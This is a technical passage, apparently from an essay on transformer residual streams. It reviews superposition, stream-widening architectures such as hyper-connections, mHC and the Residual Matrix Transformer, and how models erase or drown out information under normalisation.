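Another result from Li and colleagues shows how deletion could help. A group of readers usually needs only some of the features in the stream, but the rest still cause interference. If the needed features make up a quarter of the active directions, and the rest are independent of them, the stream must be four times as wide as it would be without the rest. Suppose that nothing will read 75 of the 100 active features in the example above again. Removing them would halve the reading error, from 0.16 to 0.08. A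 model could therefore gain from deleting unused features, though this doesn't show that any model deletes them for that reason.

### Superposition in trained toy models

The calculations show that a stream can hold more features than dimensions, but not that training finds such an arrangement. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network was trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. In the data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

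With five features, two dimensions and no zeros in the data, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. A version without a final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

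An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity and the ReLU matter. Two features share a single dimension, one written as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU on the stored number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active 0.25% of the time. Storing only the first feature would instead miss the second 5% of the time. A purely linear readout of the shared dimension explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

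A transformer's neurons have an activation function that can filter out small interference. An attention head applies no such function to its values, so it copies any interference it reads along with a feature.

Elhage and colleagues say of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Overlap between features is also weak evidence that a network lacks room for them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons came to respond to several features even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random initial weights had put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

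### Computing with overlapping features

A transformer also has to compute new features from those in the stream, which is more demanding than storing them. The standard test case is the logical AND, which is 1 if two given features are both active and 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but computing it this way for every pair of *m* features would take $m(m-1)/2$ neurons.

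Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer neurons when few input features are active. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it responds only if at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair then shows whether both are active. Some of these neurons also respond to other active features, but averaging keeps the error small. When the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows as $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors.

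The errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that clean up the features. A network of width *d* can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. Layers can only add to a residual stream, so a correction layer there would have to cancel the interference by adding its negative. Some neurons that write against what they read could be cancelling interference rather than clearing out old information.

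In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) count bits to derive an upper limit on how many ANDs a network can compute. Suppose one fixed network design must be able to compute any ordered list of *M* ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. The same *M* ANDs can be put in $M!$ different orders, so the weights must hold about $M \log M$ bits to specify one of them. A network with a constant number of layers of *n* neurons has on the order of $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a constant number of bits, $M \log M$ is at most of order $n^2$, so *M* is at most of order $n^2/\log n$. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

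With all constants set to one and logarithms in base 2, a width of 4,096 would allow circuits of width 260,000 in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, and 1.4 million computed features under Adler and Shavit's limit. These numbers show only the scaling, since the constants and logarithmic factors can be enormous. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) associates the higher figure with rounding the features to exact values after each stage. Shi and colleagues object that this can't be the whole explanation, because any reading with an error below one half becomes exact once it is rounded. They also point out that the two results concern different tasks and count different resources. This objection seems right, so one shouldn't treat the two figures as competing estimates of the same capacity.

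Adler and Shavit's limit comes from the number of weights, not directly from the width of the stream. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights, about $8d^2$, and each additional block adds another MLP layer of the same size. A deeper model can therefore compute more features in total without a wider stream.

Training does not always find these efficient solutions. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The first network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A follow-up found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task and disappeared when the mixing was removed. In a third study, networks trained on the usual squared error handled only half the features.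 When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

### What the neuron count leaves out

The 2021 count treats every neuron as if it were sending its own message. Take that literally for a moment, and suppose that each neuron writes in its own random direction and that active neurons all write equally strongly. If there are *r* neurons per dimension before some point and a fraction *p* of them are active, then *k* = *prd*, and the reading error is

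$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \sqrt{p\,r} .$$

With *r* = 100 and 1% of the neurons active, the error is 1, as large as the signal. At the midpoint of Muse Glimmer it would be 0.88, and in GPT-2 small 0.49. With *r* = 100, the error would fall to 0.16 only if no more than about one neuron in 4,000 were active at a given position. On these assumptions, the stream of a deep model would be badly crowded even when few neurons are active.

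In practice, active neurons don't all write equally strongly. GELU and Swish neurons rarely output exactly zero, so counting the non-zero ones would greatly overstate the interference. The variance of the interference depends on the sum of the squared outputs, so a neuron that writes a tenth as strongly as another contributes only a hundredth as much.

The weakest assumption is that each neuron writes a separate message, since many neurons can write the same thing. In a stream of width 4,096 with *r* = 100, 1% of the neurons is 4,096. If these form 100 groups of about 41, and each group writes in a single direction, the stream carries only 100 messages. The signals then grow along with the interference, and the relative error returns to 0.16. One neuron can also contribute to several messages, as in the last of the toy experiments, where one neuron helped represent 10 or more features.

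The count establishes that components must share dimensions, but not that sharing them does much harm. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites work by Kong and colleagues (2025) in which reducing interference between features, without adding parameters, improved performance. This suggests that interference harms performance in at least some networks. The best way to test how much a language model loses through a narrow stream is to change the stream's width.

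### Limits on attention

Some research uses "bandwidth" for a different limit, the amount of information attention can move between positions. In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues model a transformer whose attention heads can pass on only a limited amount of information. They prove that some problems need a lot of this bandwidth, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, given a list of its links. The versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini they tested solved tasks that need little bandwidth but failed on fairly small instances of tasks that need a lot.

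This limit would remain even if every residual stream had room to spare, because a head in GPT-2 small adds up what it takes from all positions into one vector of 64 numbers, however long the prompt is. Erasing information from the stream at one position doesn't lengthen that vector. The facts needed for an answer may all be clearly readable in their own streams and still not fit through the heads that have to bring them together.

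However, Schnabel and colleagues prove that writing out suitable intermediate steps can turn any of their high-bandwidth problems into one that needs little bandwidth. Each written token also adds a new position with its own stream, so a model can spread its intermediate results over many vectors instead of keeping them all in one.

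## What happens when the stream is made wider or narrower

If a narrow stream holds a transformer back, widening it should lower the loss even when the layers do no extra computation. This can't be tested in a plain transformer, because every head and neuron reads and writes vectors as wide as the stream, so a wider stream means larger weight matrices in every block. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculate that doubling the stream's width in a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and raises the FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations per example, by about 94%. The larger model would do better, but the added parameters and computation could explain the improvement.

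Several newer designs get around this by letting the stream and the layers differ in size.

### Several streams, one set of layers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, gave each position *n* parallel streams, $x_1$ to $x_n$, each as wide as the original one. The attention and MLP layers keep their usual width. The model works as follows:

1. It copies the token's embedding into all *n* streams.
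2. Before each layer, it takes a weighted sum of the streams, $u = \sum_i a_i x_i$, which has the width of a single stream.
3. The layer computes its output $F(u)$ from this sum as usual.
4. The model mixes the streams with an *n* by *n* matrix $M$ and adds the layer's output to each stream with a separate weight:

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\,F(u) .$$

5. After the last layer, it adds up the streams and applies the unembedding.

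Training sets the read weights $a_i$, the write weights $b_i$ and the mixing matrix. In the version that worked best, the model also adjusts them for each token, based on what the streams contain. This adds only 0.02% to the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model with four streams.

Suppose there are two streams and no mixing. Layer 1 writes its output $o_1$ only to the first stream, and layer 2 writes $o_2$ only to the second. The streams then contain $e + o_1$ and $e + o_2$, where $e$ is the embedding. If layer 3 reads only the first stream, it receives $e + o_1$, whereas in a plain transformer it would receive $e + o_1 + o_2$. Layer 3 avoids interference from $o_2$ without anything erasing it, so a later layer can still read $o_2$ from the second stream. Hyper-connections therefore let each position store more, but each layer still works on one vector of ordinary width.

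Zhu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. An ordinary model reached a validation loss of 2.811. With hyper-connections, the loss was 2.819 for one stream, 2.802 for two, 2.781 for four and 2.778 for eight. In a 7-billion-parameter model, four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 with about 0.15% more computation. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, benefited more, and its training converged 1.8 times faster.

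The learned weights also show that most layers draw mainly on the few layers before them and on some of the very first ones. The input embedding reaches most layers but is almost absent from the final vector passed to the unembedding. Zhu and colleagues point out that the embedding would do harm there, especially in a model like theirs that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The model therefore removes the embedding at the end, apparently to avoid a bad prediction rather than to save room.

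### Keeping the mixing stable

A model with 30 blocks applies 60 mixing matrices in a row. If each one amplified the streams by 10%, together they would amplify them by a factor of about 300. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that in a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, the worst-case amplification across layers peaked at about 3,000. The loss also jumped unexpectedly around training step 12,000.

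Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore restricted the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Each stream then becomes a weighted average of the old streams, and the average over all streams stays the same. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so amplification cannot build up with depth. The model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting matrix is only approximately doubly stochastic, but the peak amplification fell to about 1.6.

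The four-stream version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than that of the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model. It scored 53.8 on the GSM8K test of school mathematics, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model, and 63.4 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 59.0. Training took 6.7% longer, mostly because the computer has to move four streams in and out of memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using mHC in DeepSeek's newer models.

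The mixing may be unnecessary. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, removed it and kept only the learned read and write weights. Their 30-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.561, the same as mHC and lower than the single stream's 1.579. It averaged 63.1 over fourteen benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for mHC and 59.3 for the single stream. They also let groups of four layers compute their weights from the same state, which cut the extra training time at the largest width tested from 7.0% to 2.4%.

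### More than four streams

*xHC* (2026) reports that going from four to sixteen streams in a 2.5-billion-parameter mHC model lowered the loss by just 0.006 and increased the computation by 32%. If lack of room were the only problem, the extra streams should have helped much more.

*xHC* attributes the small benefit to how little each layer writes. A layer produces one output vector, and each stream receives some multiple of it, so the streams' contents become redundant when there are many of them. The paper proposes giving the MLP layers three more vectors to write, each a weighted combination of the layer's outputs at the current position and a few preceding ones. To save computation, each layer can read all sixteen streams but updates only four.

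With these changes, going from four to sixteen streams lowered the loss by 0.012 for 4% more computation. To reach the same loss as this design, an ordinary transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute and mHC about 1.19 times as much. Some of this improvement may have little to do with storage, because the extra vectors bring in information from neighbouring tokens, which could be useful even with one stream. But when *xHC* added them to mHC models with four, eight and sixteen streams, the benefit grew with the number of streams. That fits the idea that the additional streams had lacked distinct information to store.

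### A stream stored as a matrix

Mak and Flanigan enlarge the stream in a different way. In their Residual Matrix Transformer, each position has a matrix $X$ with $K$ rows and 64 columns instead of a vector. An attention head writes a 64-entry vector $v$ by multiplying it with a learned address $k$, a vector of $K$ entries, and adding the result:

$$X \leftarrow X + k\,v^\top .$$

(Mak and Flanigan call $k$ a key, but it is not an attention key.) A later head reads with its own learned address $r$. If the matrix contains two such vectors, the head receives

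$$r^\top X = (r \cdot k_1)\,v_1^\top + (r \cdot k_2)\,v_2^\top .$$

If $r$ equals $k_1$, which has length one and is orthogonal to $k_2$, the head gets exactly $v_1$. Otherwise it also gets some of $v_2$, the same kind of interference as in an ordinary stream. Longer addresses allow more of them to be orthogonal. They hardly change the size of the model, because a head still computes with vectors of 64 entries. The MLP layers read and write several such vectors at a time and otherwise work as usual.

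Mak and Flanigan trained six models the size of GPT-2 small, with residual streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers. The models' addresses ranged from 6 to 64 entries, while their parameter counts and computation differed by less than 1%. Loss fell with each increase in stream width. The model with 4,096 numbers needed 25% fewer training tokens to match the final loss of the model with 768, the width of GPT-2 small.

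The matrix format doesn't explain this improvement, because with equal stream sizes the new design and an ordinary transformer had almost the same training loss, 3.42 and 3.43. The main practical drawback is speed. In a larger comparison, a matrix model with a fourfold stream needed 58% fewer FLOPs than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss but took 4% longer. The models had at most 405 million parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether much wider streams also lack capacity.

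### When the output has to contain noise

The largest effect of widening comes from image generation. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. During training it receives a mixture of a clean image $x$ and noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon ,$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network can predict the clean image $x$ or the velocity $v = x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image. Since $x_t$ is known, either prediction gives the other:

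$$v = \frac{x - x_t}{1 - t} .$$

The choice of what the model predicts still matters a great deal. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, trained transformers that divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keep one stream per patch. They measured image quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Predicting the clean image gave an FID of 10.19, while predicting the velocity failed completely, with an FID of 139.83.

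A patch has 768 numbers, three colour values for each of 256 pixels. Clean patches are mostly smooth, so 8 directions account for 90% of their variation. The velocity also contains the noise, which varies equally in all directions, so reaching 90% takes 668. A network that predicts the clean image can discard most of the noise at the start, because the formula adds $x_t$ back afterwards. If the network predicts the velocity instead, every layer has to carry the noise through to the output while also helping to work out what the image shows.

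Four-stream mHC leaves the number of parameters and the amount of computation nearly unchanged. Liang and colleagues tested it on pixels and on features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model:

| What the network predicts | FID with one stream | FID with four streams |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, from pixels | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Velocity, from pixels | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| Clean features, DINOv2 | 5.50 | 3.93 |
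| Velocity, DINOv2 | 16.56 | 3.98 |

The additional streams helped most where the network had the most to carry, as the capacity explanation predicts. This difference isn't conclusive, because a failing model also has much more room for improvement than one that already works. But a second experiment supports the same explanation, showing that a single stream was wide enough once it no longer had to carry the noise. Liang and colleagues went back to one stream and gave the velocity model a direct connection from the noisy input to the output, scaled by one learned number. Its FID was 9.99, better than with four streams.

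How the model divides the space also matters. When each of the four streams handled its own quarter of the patch, the FID fell from 25.36 to 13.25 with no increase in total width.

Language models are closer to the clean-image case, because the final stream has to identify the next token, not reproduce its input in full detail. They should therefore gain less from a wider stream, and so far they have.

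### Squeezing the stream to 40 numbers

Companies often split large models across several machines, each of which holds a few blocks and sends its streams to the next. Sending streams over ordinary internet connections is slow, so *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compresses them at these boundaries. Its main model has 2 billion parameters, eight blocks and a stream of width 4,096. It passes only 40 numbers per position from each block to the next, or 32 in a stricter version.

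At a boundary, the model keeps the first 40 entries of the stream and drops the other 4,056. A small network compresses the last MLP layer's output to 40 numbers, which the model adds to the kept entries. On the other side, a second small network expands the resulting 40 numbers to full width for the next attention layer. The stream continues as those same 40 numbers followed by zeros, which later layers can overwrite. The whole model is trained with these bottlenecks from the start.

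The compressed models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters had a loss 0.24 to 0.30 nats higher than uncompressed ones, so the correct token's typical probability was 21–26% lower. For an 8-billion-parameter model with six boundaries, the gap was about 0.15 nats. These gaps were measured after equal training time, when most of the models with milder compression had processed 15–25% fewer tokens, so the bottleneck alone probably raises the loss by somewhat less.

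This loss is about ten times as large as the gain language models have shown from quadrupling the stream, but it is small given that 99% of the stream's entries are discarded seven times in a row. Most of a 4,096-dimensional stream's contents must be either unnecessary for later blocks or easy to compress, at least in models trained this briefly. The main comparison used about 5 billion tokens, and a model that has learned more may have more to pass on. The result also doesn't show that the layers could work in 40 dimensions, since they have the full width between boundaries.

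Aboudib and colleagues also tested an older method that restricts the layers themselves. The first seven of the eight blocks could write only to the same 40 or so directions. The gap grew during training and reached 0.40 to 0.45 nats. Adding six more blocks with the same restriction made almost no difference, although extra blocks would normally help. This looks like real crowding, but the blocks were sharing only a hundredth of the normal width.

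An informal experiment with toy transformers tested whether limited space in the residual stream makes a model forget. In the training sequences, the outcome of a random "coin" affected later tokens for a while and then became irrelevant. The models kept the outcome in the stream long after it became irrelevant. Removing it then did not change their predictions, although removing it earlier raised the loss sharply. Narrowing the stream alone did not make the models drop the outcome, probably because attention could look up the coin again at its original position. The narrower models lost some outcomes only when there were several outdated coins, starting with the oldest.

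The toy models apparently didn't delete old information by default. Even when limited space made them forget a coin, they may not have deleted anything, because each new position starts with a fresh stream. That stream contains information about an old coin only if an attention head copies it in, so a model can forget the coin by no longer copying that information.

### More capacity or easier training

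A wider stream could help because it stores more, or because the new connections make good weights easier to find. Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections for the second reason. In an ordinary transformer, the inputs to neighbouring deep layers become very similar, so additional layers contribute little. Older remedies for this weaken the gradients used in training. Hyper-connections made the inputs less similar and removed the sudden jumps in loss that were frequent in the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

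Ease of training can matter a lot in the compressed models, even when capacity stays the same. Aboudib and colleagues compared their design with one that had the same 40-number bottlenecks and parameter count, but sent the entire stream through the small networks instead of also passing 40 entries along unchanged. The comparison model hardly learned anything with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It did learn with Muon, a newer training algorithm, but its loss remained far higher.

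Most of the gain from hyper-connections is not specific to one training algorithm, so they do more than make up for a weakness of AdamW. In an 18-billion-parameter model, *xHC* raised the average benchmark score by 8.2 points with AdamW and by 6.8 with Muon, a better algorithm. Zhang and colleagues, who used Muon throughout, also found a benefit.

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep some parts of a hyper-connection and fix the others. The one-stream models of Zhu and colleagues had learned connection weights but no extra storage, and did slightly worse than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues tested more combinations with four streams in a 15-billion-parameter model. "Fixed" here means that a layer reads the plain average of the streams or writes equally to all of them:

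| Read weights | Write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single stream | – | – | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| Learned | Fixed | None | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Learned | None | 1.676 |
| Learned | Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |

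The second row's result follows from simple algebra, so it doesn't show that four times the storage is useless. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged, and the layers read only that average, so the model computes the same thing as an ordinary transformer. In the third row, all four streams receive the same outputs and remain identical copies. The read weights then only rescale the layer's input, and normalisation undoes the rescaling.

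In the fourth row, the layers again receive only the average, but the model can adjust how strongly each layer's output counts. This is equivalent to a single stream with scaled outputs, and it achieves only 0.002 of the 0.018 improvement, so better scaling is not the main benefit. The loss falls substantially only when the streams can hold different information and the layers can use the differences.

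Two possibilities remain, more storage and more selective reading, and hyper-connections provide both. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) treats them as complementary, with the wider stream adding capacity and the read and write weights determining how the model uses it. Storage alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, two earlier designs that double the size of the stored state, AltUp and ResiDual, both did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Trained models also don't always make full use of their streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that one stream often becomes dominant, and that countering this improves the predictions.

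The Residual Matrix Transformer comes closest to changing storage alone, since its six versions read and write in the same way and differ only in address length. But Mak and Flanigan's formulas imply that address length also affects how strongly signals and gradients pass through the model at the start of training. So ease of training was not perfectly constant, though storage capacity is the simpler explanation for why loss fell with every increase in size.

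## What counts as deleting information, and how it differs from drowning it out

Whether information persists until a layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues claim, depends on where the model normalises. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) explains that the original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, while modern language models usually normalise only the copy that a layer reads. In the original design, the stream's existing contents can shrink with each addition. If each new output is as large as the stream and orthogonal to it, normalisation divides their sum by √2. After ten additions, an old output is 1/32 of its original size, although no component has deleted it.

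Some current models also rescale the stream. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides it by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which stops it from growing with depth. This shrinks every term by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Each layer normalises its input anyway, so it receives almost exactly what it would have without the division.

### Written, read and removed

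Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, define erasure as three steps within one run of the model:

1. A component adds its output to the stream.
2. Later components read that output and use it.
3. Another component reads it as well and writes its negative.

To measure how much of an output $b$ is left in a later stream $x$, they use the projection ratio

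$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. Because the dot product is linear, the stream's ratio is the sum of the ratios of all its terms. The component that wrote the output contributes 1. If three later components contribute −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and nothing else in the stream overlaps with $b$, a tenth of the output remains.

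A negative contribution doesn't establish the third step, because in a crowded stream a component may write against $b$ for reasons unrelated to $b$. Janiak and colleagues therefore reran the model, subtracting the writer's output from the suspected eraser's input. If the suspected eraser then stops writing against $b$, it was responding to that output. They used this test on attention heads in a four-layer model.

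Erasing a vector from one position's residual stream doesn't necessarily erase the information it carried. Before the erasure, attention heads may have copied the information to other positions, and neurons may have used it to compute something else. A later component can also undo an incomplete erasure. If 10% of the vector is left, a component with input weights ten times as large reads it at full strength, but it also reads ten times as much interference.

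### Changes that look like erasure

Deletion may be conditional, as Elhage and colleagues noted. Suppose an early layer responds to the word "bank" by writing both "finance" and "riverside", and a later neuron removes "finance" if the sentence has mentioned a canoe. The neuron writes the negative of what it reads to correct an interpretation, which would be useful even in a stream with unlimited room. Clearing used information should happen on nearly every input that contains it, whereas conditional deletion leaves the same information in place on many inputs. An ordinary neuron's weights look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking when the neuron is active.

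A layer may also remove an old value in order to replace it. *Deep Delta Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain addition makes this awkward. To change a stored 3 into a 5, a layer has to add 2, so it must first compute that the current value is 3. The old value disappears, but the direction stays in use, so no space is freed. Such a replacement can't always be detected from the stream's overall size. If the stream is (1, 1) and a layer adds (−1, 1), the result is (0, 2). The first entry has been erased, although the layer's output is orthogonal to the stream and the stream has become longer.

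Information can also stay in the stream without anything reading it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took prompts that required several steps of reasoning and replaced the stream at one position with an uninformative average from the same layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, on an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer in the first half of the network but made almost no difference in the second. Qwen 3 models used the prompt's tokens for more of their layers. By the middle of Llama, the later positions had apparently received the information the answer depended on, so whatever remained at the earlier positions could stay there harmlessly. Finding that old content is useless at some depth therefore doesn't show that the model has removed it.

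The last thing that can be mistaken for deletion is lowering a token's score. A component that writes against the unembedding direction of " Paris" reduces the logit of " Paris". This is erasure only if the component is cancelling something an earlier component wrote. Otherwise, the component is adding evidence against the token, which can push the logit below where it would be if no component had written anything about Paris.

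Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate what a component contributes to the prediction, can't distinguish deleting information from drowning it out. It applies the unembedding directly to the component's output and ignores all later layers. Suppose an early head's output happens to point partly towards " Paris", adding 2.0 to the logit, and a later head erases 90% of that output. The method assigns +2.0 to the early head and −1.8 to the later one, which makes them look like evidence for and against " Paris", even though only 10% of the early head's output reaches the unembedding. As Janiak and colleagues put it, the method assumes that a direction written to the stream is conserved to the end.

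### How much one neuron removes

Let the stream contain an amount $c$ of a direction $u$ of length one, and let σ be the number by which normalisation divides. A neuron with input weight $u$ reads $c/\sigma$. If its output weight is $-a\,u$ and it passes on its input unchanged, as an active ReLU neuron does, it adds

$$-a\,\frac{c}{\sigma}\,u, \qquad \text{which leaves} \qquad c\left(1 - \frac{a}{\sigma}\right) .$$

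The deletion is complete only if $a$ equals σ. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the stream was (7, 5, 1), σ was 5, and the projection on the input weight (0.6, 0.8, 0) was 8.2. With output weight (−0.6, −0.8, 0), $a$ is 1, so the neuron removes a fifth of that projection and leaves 6.56. With (−3, −4, 0), $a$ is 5 and the neuron removes all of it. The cosine similarity between input and output weights is −1 in both cases, so it indicates the direction of a neuron's effect but not its size. Several neurons can also remove the projection together, since ten with $a$ = 0.5 have the same effect as one with $a$ = 5.

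Training fixes $a$, but σ differs from token to token. For a neuron with $a$ = 5, the results are:

| Actual scale σ | Share of the content left |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | −100% |
| 4 | −25% |
| 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 10 | 50% |

If the true scale is 20% larger than the one the neuron is set for, 17% of the content remains. If it is 20% smaller, a quarter of the content remains, with its sign reversed. If it is half the expected scale, the content keeps its full magnitude and only its sign changes.

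The same arithmetic applies to an attention head that attends only to the current position and has the value-output matrix $-a\,uu^\top$. If only 70% of its attention is on that position, the effective coefficient falls from $a$ to $0.7a$, and the head also subtracts part of what the other positions contain along $u$.

Superposition makes deletion slightly less precise, because the neuron removes everything that lies along $u$, including the overlap from other features. A feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $u$ contributes a tenth of its strength to what the neuron reads, but a complete deletion reduces that feature's projection onto its own direction by only 0.1², or 1%.

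### Positive and negative content

A ReLU neuron with input weight $u$ is inactive when $c$ is negative, so it deletes only positive content. That may be enough for a feature whose value is never negative. It can even be an advantage when two features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, because the neuron then deletes only the first.

Deleting the component along $u$ whether $c$ is positive or negative takes a second neuron, with input weight $-u$ and output weight $+a\,u$. When $c$ is negative, this neuron reads $|c|/\sigma$ and adds $a|c|/\sigma$ along $u$, which again leaves $c(1 - a/\sigma)$. In both neurons, the output weight points in the opposite direction to the input weight.

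A single ordinary neuron can also perform this deletion if it is nearly always active. Suppose $c/\sigma$ always lies between −2 and 2 and the neuron's constant $b$ is 3. Its input is then always positive, and it adds $-a(c/\sigma + 3)\,u$. The $-a(c/\sigma)\,u$ term is the desired deletion, and the layer's constant output term can cancel the remaining $-3a\,u$. GELU behaves nearly the same for inputs this far above zero.

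Gated neurons handle both signs as long as the gate is open, but they can be more sensitive to the scale. The gate value also comes from the normalised stream, so it is proportional to 1/σ if the content that opens the gate has a fixed size in the raw stream. Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so the neuron's output then varies as 1/σ² for a given $c$. If the scale is 20% larger than expected, 31% of the content is left instead of 17%. If it is 20% smaller, the neuron overshoots by 56% instead of 25%.

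### Can a layer predict the scale?

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that normalisation hides the length of the residual stream, which a layer would need to scale its output correctly. The layer gives the same output for two streams that point the same way but differ in length. They argue that a layer can therefore only match the average scale, so its output is too small for some tokens and too large for others.

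How much this matters depends on how widely the scale varies. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the norms (lengths) of the stream vectors within a layer cluster tightly around a common value. If they vary by 5%, a neuron set for the average removes about 5% too little or too much, which is good enough for most purposes. The paper also cites an argument by Menary and colleagues (2024) that parts of the stream can work independently only if each keeps a roughly constant length, because they all share one normalisation factor. Deletion would also be easier in a model that meets this condition for other reasons.

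The normalised stream may also contain clues to its original length. If every stream has the same amount $K$ of some direction, a neuron that reads this direction gets $K/\sigma$, which is smaller for longer streams. Recovering $c$ from $c/\sigma$ and $K/\sigma$ requires a division, which a layer of neurons can approximate but a single neuron can't. So the claim that a layer has no access to the scale seems too strong, although a precise deletion would take more neurons.

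Deep Delta Learning avoids the problem by building erasure into the architecture. The attention or MLP layer supplies a direction $k$ of length one, and two small additional networks supply a target value $v$ and a strength β between 0 and 2. The model then updates the stream by

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x)\,k .$$

The old content along $k$ is multiplied by 1 − β, which has the same form as 1 − $a$/σ above. But the model computes $k \cdot x$ from the raw stream, so it needs no estimate of the scale, and β = 1 replaces the old value exactly.

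In models the size of GPT-2 small, this lowered the loss from 2.854 to 2.848. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the erasing term $-\beta(k \cdot x)k$, the loss rose to 2.861, higher than an ordinary transformer's, so the term is essential to this design. But at the size of GPT-2 medium, the full update improved on the ordinary transformer by just 0.001, and each result comes from a single training run. Either ordinary transformers already approximate exact erasure fairly well, or they gain little from it.

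Figliolia and Millidge first tried another remedy, multiplying each layer's output by the current scale of the stream. The neuron described above would then leave $c(1 - a)$ at any scale. But training was very unstable, because early on a layer's output tends to point the same way as its input, so each layer multiplied the stream's length. Their final design removes the part of the output that lies along the whole stream and sets the length of the rest relative to the stream's length. It had a lower loss than ordinary models at every depth tested, from 18 to 40 layers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The lower loss could have many causes besides better erasure.

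### Making new information louder

A model can reduce the influence of old outputs without cancelling them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that normalisation makes the stream's direction matter far more than its length. If later layers write larger vectors, an old output stays in the sum, but normalisation shrinks it to a fraction of its former strength before subsequent layers read it.

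An informal analysis of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, found that the stream's norm grew steadily by about 4.5% per block from block 5 to block 41 of 48, a total factor of $1.045^{36}$, or about 4.9. An output written at block 5 that later blocks leave unchanged is therefore about a fifth as large, relative to the stream, by block 41.

If the layers' outputs grow at the same rate, a feature written at block 41 is 4.9 times as large as one written at block 5. For a component that reads the newer feature, each old feature then adds only 1/24 (1/4.9²) as much variance to the interference as another new one would. Growth thus gives new features most of the benefit of deleting the old ones. But it increases interference for components that read old features, because each new feature adds 24 times as much variance as another old one would.

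Deletion is selective, while growth of the residual stream weakens all features written at the same layer equally. To keep an old feature readable, some component has to read it and write more of it in the same direction. A neuron that strengthens what it detects could do this.

### Why the stream grows

Each layer of GPT-2 XL receives an input of standard size, yet later layers produce larger outputs. Their weights could be responsible, or the stream could contain something that makes later layers respond more strongly. The analysis tested this in two ways:

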